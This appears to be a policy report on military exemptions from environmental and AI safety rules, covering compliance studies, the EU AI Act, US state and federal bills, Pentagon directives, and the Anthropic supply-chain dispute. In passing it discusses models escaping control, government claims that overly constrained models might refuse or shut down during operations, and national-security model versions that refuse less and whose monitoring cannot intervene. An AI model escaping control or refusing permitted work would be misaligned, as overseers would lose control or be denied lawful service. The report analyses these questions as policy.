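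The department's argument about lawsuits deserves more weight than GAO gave it. A ruling that closed a firing range would do serious harm, even if no court had yet issued one, and the 2002 ruling on migratory birds had shown that a court could find routine training unlawful. But the department did not estimate how likely such a ruling was or how much harm it would do, though it could have.

The exemptions Congress did grant seem to have changed little on land. Fish and Wildlife Service officials told GAO that critical habitat designations would have had very little effect on training. GAO found no case in which the changes to the bird and endangered-species laws had harmed wildlife. Some protected species were doing well on military land. The number of San Clemente loggerhead shrikes, an endangered bird, rose from about 18 in 2000 to more than 88 in 2007, partly because of a Navy breeding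 program. The marine-mammal exemption mattered more, because it allowed sonar training that the law would otherwise have prevented, and its effect on whales was still unclear.

A defense ministry seeking an exemption from an AI safety rule could probably provide better evidence than the Pentagon did in 2008, because it could test the same model with and without the required safeguard. Officials would still have to judge how much a lower test score matters in combat, but legislators could weigh a measured loss in performance against the danger of removing the safeguard.

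### Public and private facilities under the same rules

It is easier to study whether governments obey safety rules as well as private firms do, because in some industries both run the same kind of facility under the same law. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared government and private compliance with the Clean Air Act at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and with the Safe Drinking Water Act at 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities.

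The two political scientists expected governments to comply less than private firms, for two reasons. A public manager who needs a new filter has to persuade politicians or voters to pay for it, while a private firm can more easily pass the cost on to its customers. Penalties also work less well on a public body, because the EPA can't credibly threaten to shut down the Navy, and a fine takes money from the public that the regulator is meant to protect.

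The researchers used statistical models to compare facilities, controlling for size or type, earlier violations, state, year, and the income and racial makeup of the surrounding county.

| Facilities | Outcome | Public compared with similar private facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Out of compliance during the year | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | High-priority violator | 20% more likely |
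| Power plants and hospitals | Fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities | Health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities | Monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more |
| Water utilities | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

These differences are smaller than they may seem from the percentages. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, and public ownership raised that chance by roughly one percentage point. Regulators were about as likely to take some punitive step against a public violator as against a private one, and the clear difference was in fines. When the researchers included every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still appeared to comply less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

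*Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001), an earlier survey, found more mixed results. It compared public and private violations law by law, mostly with EPA data from 1998. Governments did worse under the Clean Water Act. They did about as well as private owners at facilities that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste, with 13 percent of the sites and 12 percent of the serious violators. They did better in drinking water, where 10 percent of local government systems were in significant noncompliance, against 13 percent of private ones. The difference probably reflects size, since many private systems are tiny and can't afford expert staff. Konisky and Teodoro left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people and adjusted for size among the rest, which may be why they found the opposite.

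The findings on power plants and water utilities apply only partly to military sites, because most of the public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's study belonged to local governments. The federal government owned 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities, though these facilities showed broadly the same pattern of violations. A military base may be harder to regulate than a city waterworks because it can classify its test results and argue in court that national defense depends on it. But it may also be better able to afford compliance, since Congress gives the armed forces far more money than most towns can raise.

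All the facilities in the study also had an outside regulator. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of weaker penalties, but provide little evidence about an agency that writes and enforces its own rules, as the Energy Department does for its weapons plants.

Superfund cleanups come somewhat closer to self-regulation, because federal agencies have more control over cleaning up their own sites than private polluters do. Davies and Probst found that by June 1999 the main cleanup measures were complete or under way at 10 percent of the federal sites on the national priority list, compared with 47 percent of the sites known to be private. Some federal sites, such as Hanford, are among the largest and most complex, so the agencies' greater control may explain only part of the gap.

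### Federal facilities before and after the threat of fines

Federal agencies complied poorly with hazardous-waste law before a 1992 statute exposed them to fines for violations. GAO's 1986 audit *Hazardous Waste* found that more than half of the federal facilities cited for violations were still out of compliance at least six months later. Regulators had seldom done more than send warning letters.

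GAO's *Federal Facilities' Compliance With the Clean Water Act* (1989) reported that 30 of 150 major federal facilities were violating water pollution rules, twice the rate for other facilities. Over 40 percent of the violators had been doing so for a year or more, mainly because facilities gave compliance low priority. The Navy and the Energy Department had the highest rates of noncompliance.

Federal facilities' compliance with hazardous-waste law improved after 1992. According to FedCenter's *Feds Still Improving 25 Years After Passage*, the share of inspected facilities without significant violations rose from 44 percent in 1993 to 88 percent in 1998, and was about 90 percent in 2018. An EPA official told Davies and Probst that the Defense and Energy Departments used to routinely deny that the waste law applied to them, but "we're pretty much past that, I think."

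The EPA began measuring this only in 1993, so its data can't show whether compliance was already improving before then. GAO noticed agencies paying more attention to the waste law as early as 1985.

The Clean Water Act offers a comparison, because the 1992 law did not allow fines under it. *Report on federal facilities environmental compliance* (Siegel, 2004) gives EPA figures for both laws. Between 1993 and 2002, federal compliance with the hazardous-waste law rose from 55 to 94 percent. (This starting figure differs from FedCenter's, presumably because the EPA measured compliance in more than one way.) Compliance with the Clean Water Act fell from 94 percent in 1993 to 52 percent in 2001, then partly recovered. Compliance with the air, drinking-water and toxic-substances laws stayed steady through 1998, according to FMLink's *EPA Issues Compliance Record of Federal Government*. Federal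 agencies improved most under the hazardous-waste law, which had just begun to allow fines against them, so a general increase in care for the environment does not fully explain the improvement.

This is moderately strong evidence that fines helped. But Siegel also cites a suggestion that water compliance fell because the government did fewer inspections. And judging from GAO's 1989 count, about 80 percent of major federal facilities were then obeying the water rules, so compliance may have risen to 94 percent by 1993 without any new threat of fines.

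If fines did work, it was probably because they helped managers of federal facilities get money for environmental work, not because they were large. In 2022 the EPA fined the Army Corps of Engineers $60,191 for waste violations at a water-treatment plant in Washington, a trivial amount for the Army. Siegel, who directed a group that monitors military cleanups, argues that managers struggle to get this money unless a regulator is clearly demanding the work. Even a small fine gives them evidence of that demand to show the people who control the budget.

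### Violations that nobody records

Regulators can count only the violations they learn about. A utility that skips its water tests commits a monitoring violation, but it may also avoid discovering a health violation. Since public utilities skipped or mishandled monitoring more often, Konisky and Teodoro may have underestimated how much worse public utilities' water was. Inspections can distort the figures in the other direction, because regulators usually find more violations at sites they visit more often. Davies and Probst found that government hazardous-waste sites received about their fair share of inspections in 1998, so inspection frequency probably did not bias the hazardous-waste comparison much.

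Compliance figures also leave out harm that no rule yet forbids. The EPA set no limits on PFAS in drinking water until 2024, so a base could have contaminated its neighbors' wells for decades without committing a drinking-water violation. In fiscal year 2025, the EPA and the Army tested for PFAS at five Army installations to protect nearby drinking water.

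## What AI laws and military AI policies say about defense uses

Most AI laws regulate how people use a system, or what its developer must test, record and disclose. Very few would limit how capable a model may become. Legislators have only begun to propose such limits, so nearly all the defense exemptions now in AI law concern use and disclosure. These exemptions let an army do things with AI that a company or a police force may not do. If an army were exempt from a capability limit, it could have a stronger model than anyone else.

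### The European Union's exclusion

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few practices, such as scoring people by their social behavior, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or policing. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the act's scope insofar as anyone, whether a ministry or a private company, sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes."

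The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the act, gives two reasons for exempting defense uses. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the recital calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. International law only partly makes up for the exemption. It forbids attacks on civilians, and many states have a treaty duty to check that new weapons are lawful, but it doesn't require manufacturers to keep logs or meet an accuracy standard.

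The act's requirements depend on how people use a system. A target-recognition program built only for an army is outside the act. If border police later use it to look for smugglers, even temporarily, the act applies, and the police must make sure the program complies. If a company sells the program to both armies and police from the start, the company must make it comply, though the army's own use remains outside the act. An army may also use an ordinary civilian product, modified or not, without following the act.

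The word "exclusively" therefore matters most to suppliers. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out that a company selling to both intelligence agencies and police would need two versions of its system, one of them compliant, to use the exclusion. The article says the exempt version would probably not be profitable. That is plausible for surveillance software, which police and intelligence agencies both buy. It is less convincing for weapons, because firms such as Helsing, a German maker of military drones and software, sell mainly to armed forces and have little reason to build a civilian version.

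### Where national security ends

The EU's AI Act covers police work to protect public security but not national security activities, and terrorism or a cyberattack can fall under either. For the EU's Court of Justice, a threat to national security must be present or foreseeable, and more serious than the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder. A developer can hardly apply that test before putting a product on sale. Civil society groups fear that governments will label activities such as border management as national security.

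The court may also read the exclusion more narrowly than the governments that negotiated it do. In a 2020 case about telecommunications data, it held that the national-security exception in EU law covers only what governments do themselves. EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies. The exclusion in Article 2(3) expressly covers private companies, which an article on Verfassungsblog describes as arguably contrary to that ruling. No court has settled the point. Data protection law can still apply to a national-security system if, for example, an internet company originally collected the personal data.

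The police get a narrower form of relief than the armed forces. Under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, a national regulator may let someone use a high-risk system for exceptional reasons, such as public security, while the required checks are still under way. In an emergency the police may start using the system first and request permission afterwards, but if the regulator refuses, they must stop and discard the results. For purely military systems, the EU chose an outright exemption instead of a waiver that an outside official can refuse.

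### General-purpose models under the EU act

The EU AI Act separates AI systems, which are finished products, from general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products. Providers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk," the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

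Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and doesn't mention models. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must therefore meet the model rules even if a defense ministry is one of its customers. A model trained solely for a ministry is a harder case. The exclusion doesn't literally cover it, but the same article says the act must not affect member states' powers over national security, and a government would surely rely on that if the Commission tried to inspect its military model.

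These rules let a provider train as powerful a model as it likes if it manages the risks. But some safeguards limit what customers can do with a model. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents is less useful to a military laboratory that studies defenses against them. The exclusion would let the military use a version without those refusals, but it wouldn't oblige the company to make one.

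### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or private actors use AI.

The treaty treats defense and national security differently. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence." The organization's 1949 founding statute already kept defense out of its work, so this exclusion predates concern about AI. Article 3(2) lets each government choose whether to apply the treaty to its national security activities, on the understanding that those activities still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law.

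That condition has some force in Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, so people can still bring a case under it if an intelligence agency wrongly targets them with AI. A government that is exempt from an AI law may still have to follow older laws that restrict the same conduct.

### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law has no general exemption for defense, so companies that sell to the Pentagon must comply too.

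Two narrower provisions protect the federal government. The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government," so a developer's framework doesn't have to cover a lawful military cyberattack that uses its model. The law also doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a developer.

The contract provision could be important because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, which a classified contract may forbid. If a model behaved dangerously during secret work and the contract barred the company from telling anyone outside the federal government, the company could argue that it need not report the incident to California. The agency buying the model would then have created an exemption through the contract, without asking California or announcing it. SB 53 also lets developers redact what they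 publish to protect national security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Like California's law, the act has no general exclusion for defense suppliers. The dropped ban would have been a better test of whether defense AI would be exempted than any remaining provision, because it could have kept a capable model off the market altogether.

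FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states count deaths, injuries and damage as catastrophic only if they come from a "single incident," a limit missing from an earlier federal draft. A definition like this would have missed most of the harm from the weapons plants, because that harm built up over decades.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three serious bills on advanced AI were pending in Congress at the start of December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

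The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's exception almost word for word. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." The definition otherwise covers a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in ways such as a cyberattack, or by escaping control.

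The exception covers the government's activity but not the companies that supply it, and it doesn't clearly cover accidents. The July text separately counts "loss of control" of a model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work) as critical incidents, whether or not they meet the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model escaped control during work for the Navy, the developer might still have to report it. The word "lawful" is also open to dispute, because the part of the bill that defines the exception doesn't specify who decides whether a government activity is lawful.

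The main duties probably wouldn't apply to a government laboratory that trained its own model. They apply to a "large frontier developer," which must have more than $50 million in gross revenue, and a laboratory funded by Congress doesn't earn revenue in the ordinary sense. The drafters may only have meant to spare small companies, but the result resembles the Atomic Energy Act's exclusion of the government's own weapons plants.

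The safety test in the July text also includes whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The text doesn't limit which benefits count, so a developer could include a military advantage. This would give defense some weight in the ordinary safety test without an exemption.

The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including the company's internal use of it, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Such an order could interrupt military work that depends on the developer's servers. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors, has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

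### Suing the companies that supply military AI

Companies that supply the armed forces also have some protection from lawsuits, and that protection would apply to AI without any new law. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't.

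That defense is easier to apply to a helicopter hatch than to an AI model. The government can approve a drawing of a hatch, but it doesn't specify what a commercial model learns in training, so a court might find that the first condition was not met. If the defense did apply, the company would have to warn only of dangers it actually knew about, so a company that tested its model less would have fewer to disclose.

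*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, argues that protections written for traditional weapons can shield AI companies from responsibility even for risks they should have anticipated. The proposal would require independent testing before the military uses AI in high-risk missions and make contractors report known risks and serious incidents to the government. Companies that hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face penalties and civil liability.

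The proposal would therefore hold defense AI to rules modeled on those for other weapons, rather than exempt it from civilian rules without replacing them. It wouldn't cap capability, so a model that performs well and passes its tests could be as powerful as the military wants.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The American military mostly regulates its own use of AI. Its best-known rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, along with some less autonomous ones. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

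The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people read it that way. A commander may exercise enough judgment by deciding where and when to release an autonomous weapon and understanding what it is likely to attack. The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training, and measures to reduce the chance that a weapon attacks the wrong target or escapes control.

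The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces use them. Weapons exempt from this review include operator-supervised defenses that protect bases and crewed ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The directive doesn't cover cyber tools. These exceptions apply mostly where relying on human reaction time would reduce performance, much as the EPA gave its diesel exemption to trucks that had to operate in the field but not to buses on bases.

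The directive also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the separate review of whether the weapon is lawful. The waiver mainly avoids delay, since the review itself doesn't make a weapon less effective.

The directive is an internal policy, so a secretary can rewrite it without congressional approval, though the department must report changes to Congress within 30 days.

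### The 2024 framework and its uncertain status

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a presidential memorandum and an accompanying framework for the use of AI by national-security agencies. The framework banned some uses, such as removing human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It required safeguards such as risk assessments, testing and human oversight for other "high-impact" uses.

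An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for a particular system, with written reasons, if following them would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Because the officer worked for the agency that wanted the system, this was a weaker check than the presidential decision that a Clean Air Act waiver requires.

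In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and told officials to review actions taken under it. The revocation didn't automatically cancel the framework, and the White House had not publicly withdrawn it by early 2026. Its status is uncertain, and it probably restrains agencies very little if they aren't sure they have to follow it.

Congress put one of the same concerns into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This policy limits how AI is used, and it applies specifically to the military.

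### The January 2026 strategy and its waivers

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy goes much further than the waiver in Directive 3000.09. It creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements," meaning rules the department imposes on itself that Congress hasn't put into law. The obstacles it lists include contracting, limits on data sharing, testing and certification, and the approvals software needs before it runs on military networks. Its goal is to make the newest models available to the department within 30 days of their public release.

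The board can't waive statutes, such as the one that bars full-rate production of a major weapon until realistic operational testing is complete. But a subscription to a commercial AI model isn't normally a major weapons program, so internal rules cover much of what the military does with such models. Directive 3000.09 is also an internal rule, but it gives a specific official the power to waive it, and it's unclear from the strategy whether the new board could bypass him.

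Hegseth's remark that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" tells officials how to use the discretion that rules leave them, though it doesn't waive any requirement by itself. An officer choosing between another month of safety tests and sending a model to its users now has a written reason to send it. The strategy doesn't give similar guidance on when a model is too poorly aligned to use.

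The strategy also orders officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, so that suppliers can't forbid uses that the law allows. The terms don't change what the law prohibits. They became part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### Proposals that would limit capability or release

The other two federal bills are more relevant to the question of reduced capability. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize the Trump administration's current approach. It is unclear whether giving a model only to the armed forces would count as a release, in which case the military would have to wait for approval too.

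Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, does not mention defense uses. It describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and lists national security among the things unchecked AI threatens. The sponsors therefore present national security as a reason to regulate, whereas in the environmental laws it is mainly a reason to lift a rule.

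Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the strictest limit, a September 2026 bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If such a ban is meant to keep anyone from losing control of a superintelligent system, a defense exemption would largely defeat it, because the danger doesn't depend on who built the system.

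In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The companies would have to decide whether the limits cover a model made only for the Pentagon. An agreement among companies wouldn't bind a government program unless the government joined it.

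The existing exemptions would do little to free the military from a cap on training. An exception for lawful federal activity covers what the government does with a model, but a cap would restrict the developer before any customer received the model. To give the armed forces a stronger model than the cap allows, legislators would have to exempt the developer's military work or let the government train its own models above the cap. The EU exclusion and the revenue test in the July FRONTIER Act both leave some room for a government to train its own models, although neither text caps training.

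### How the texts divide among the four forms

The table sorts the laws, bills and policies by type of defense exemption. "Partial" means the exemption covers certain risks or contracts but not defense suppliers as a whole.

| Text | Form of exemption | Who decides | Would it limit capability or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Scope exclusion | Legislature, through the text | No cap, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw models |
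| Council of Europe convention | Scope exclusion for defense, optional for national security | Treaty text, or each government | No |
| California's SB 53 | Partial scope exclusion | Legislature, and federal agencies through contracts | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Partial scope exclusion | Legislature, through the text | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Partial scope exclusion | Congress, through the text | No cap, but officials could suspend models |
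| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Unclear | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | None in the sponsors' announcement | Not applicable | Possible limits on the pace of growth |
| OpenAI's proposal | Undecided | Participating companies | Yes, by voluntary agreement |
| *Boyle* defense | Protection from lawsuits | Courts | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Self-regulation, with a waiver | Deputy Secretary of Defense | No, but it can delay a weapon |
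| 2024 framework | Self-regulation, with a waiver | Agency's chief AI officer | No |
| January 2026 strategy | Self-regulation, with broad waivers | Barrier Removal Board | No |

None of the AI laws passed in Europe, California or New York contains a defense waiver like those in American pollution laws. Legislators either excluded defense from the start or wrote narrow exceptions into definitions. The waivers for military AI are in policies the executive branch wrote for itself, and officials at the agencies that want to use the systems grant them.

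## What governments and AI companies have done when defense needs met safeguards

One supplier, Anthropic, openly resisted Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" terms into military AI contracts. The disputed safeguards were contract terms that Anthropic had written, so to get rid of them the government needed either Anthropic's agreement or another supplier, rather than a legal exemption.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

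American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. That fall, during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

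Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that surveillance law was written before AI had its current capabilities, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

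The Pentagon would not let a supplier write its own limits on lawful uses into a contract, mainly because it believed the government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. But Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

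Officials also feared that such limits could interfere with an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If his account is right, a commander might have had to wait for the company's answer during combat.

A second episode made Michael doubt that Anthropic would stay out of military decisions. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic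 suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, supports the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military.

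### The supply-chain-risk designations

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable," but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

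Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This also affected agencies that were not part of the dispute. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons plants, sent Anthropic stop-work orders, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use a Claude model.

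On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Why two courts disagreed

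Congress requires challenges under the two laws to be filed in different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice. The case before Judge Lin in San Francisco concerned the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company had given undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and the department tests each new version before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized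 it in the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also struck down the orders that barred other agencies and contractors from dealing with the company.

The government weakened its case by acting in ways that would be unlikely if it truly expected sabotage. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws.

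The second case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Even if Anthropic can't change an installed model, it shapes the next one through training, and the military can't keep using old models forever. Katsas also accepted the government's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

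Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the judges also disagreed about what the government was doing. Lin thought it was punishing criticism, while Katsas thought it was excluding a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. The evidence Lin cites, especially the ban on unrelated business with contractors, is hard to explain as a purchasing decision. Katsas's account better fits the exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems.

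On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

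Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company "has never challenged that fundamental prerogative." If the Pentagon had let the contract end, it would have been free of both limits without a lawsuit.

The disputed limits were promises in a contract and did not make Claude less capable. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the department used the model. According to Courthouse News, Katsas asked at the May hearing why Anthropic could not build the limit on autonomous warfare into Claude itself, and the company's lawyer replied that this was not currently possible. The case therefore shows how strongly a defense department may resist limits on use, even for uses it says it doesn't want. It doesn't show whether a government would waive a law that made models weaker, because no such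 law was involved.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still matter if Congress passed such a law. As in the Navy's sonar case, the judges gave great weight to a prediction that a safeguard would cause military failures. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited in Lin's court had happened at the CDC, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

### The terms other developers accepted

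Other leading developers agreed to "all lawful use," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Their terms differed, and some kept weaker versions of the limits Anthropic wanted.

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In its published account, the company said the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI later added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

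The weapons clause depends on rules that the military partly writes. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause doesn't either. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would stop a later secretary from loosening the limit by rewriting the directive. OpenAI also kept some practical control. Its models run only in the cloud, not inside weapons, it manages its own safety filters, and employees with security clearances oversee the work. It said it had not given the Pentagon any models with their guardrails turned off.

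Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Outsiders can't tell who is right because neither company has published its full contract. But a filter that OpenAI controls could stop some misuse that Anthropic's contract terms could only forbid.

Google accepted terms that gave it less control, according to an April 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site. Its contract allows "any lawful government purpose." The parties state that they do not intend the AI to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google can't veto lawful military decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If the report is accurate, that last requirement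 comes closer to a defense exemption from safeguards than anything in the Anthropic dispute, because changing a filter changes what the model will do.

The Pentagon's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic might keep adding "new red lines." The department did not have to accept that risk because it had several other suppliers. A single company's safeguard is therefore weak protection against a customer that can go elsewhere. If a law bound every developer, the Pentagon would have no domestic supplier to switch to and would have to ask Congress for relief or find an exemption in the law.

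### Models that refuse less

Developers had been relaxing their safeguards for government customers well before the Pentagon demanded it. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. That November, Meta exempted American national-security agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in the license for its Llama models, and it later extended the exemption to allied countries.

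Anthropic has gone further and built separate models for national-security customers, called Claude Gov. When it announced them in June 2025, it said they "refuse less when engaging with classified information." An ordinary model may decline to discuss a document marked secret, since for most users having one would be a sign of a crime. But intelligence analysts read such documents every day, so these refusals make a model less useful to them.

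Lin's ruling describes how the safeguards differ between the commercial version of Claude and Claude Gov. The commercial version has three kinds: training that makes it follow human values and intentions more reliably, software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has some of this protection, but its monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

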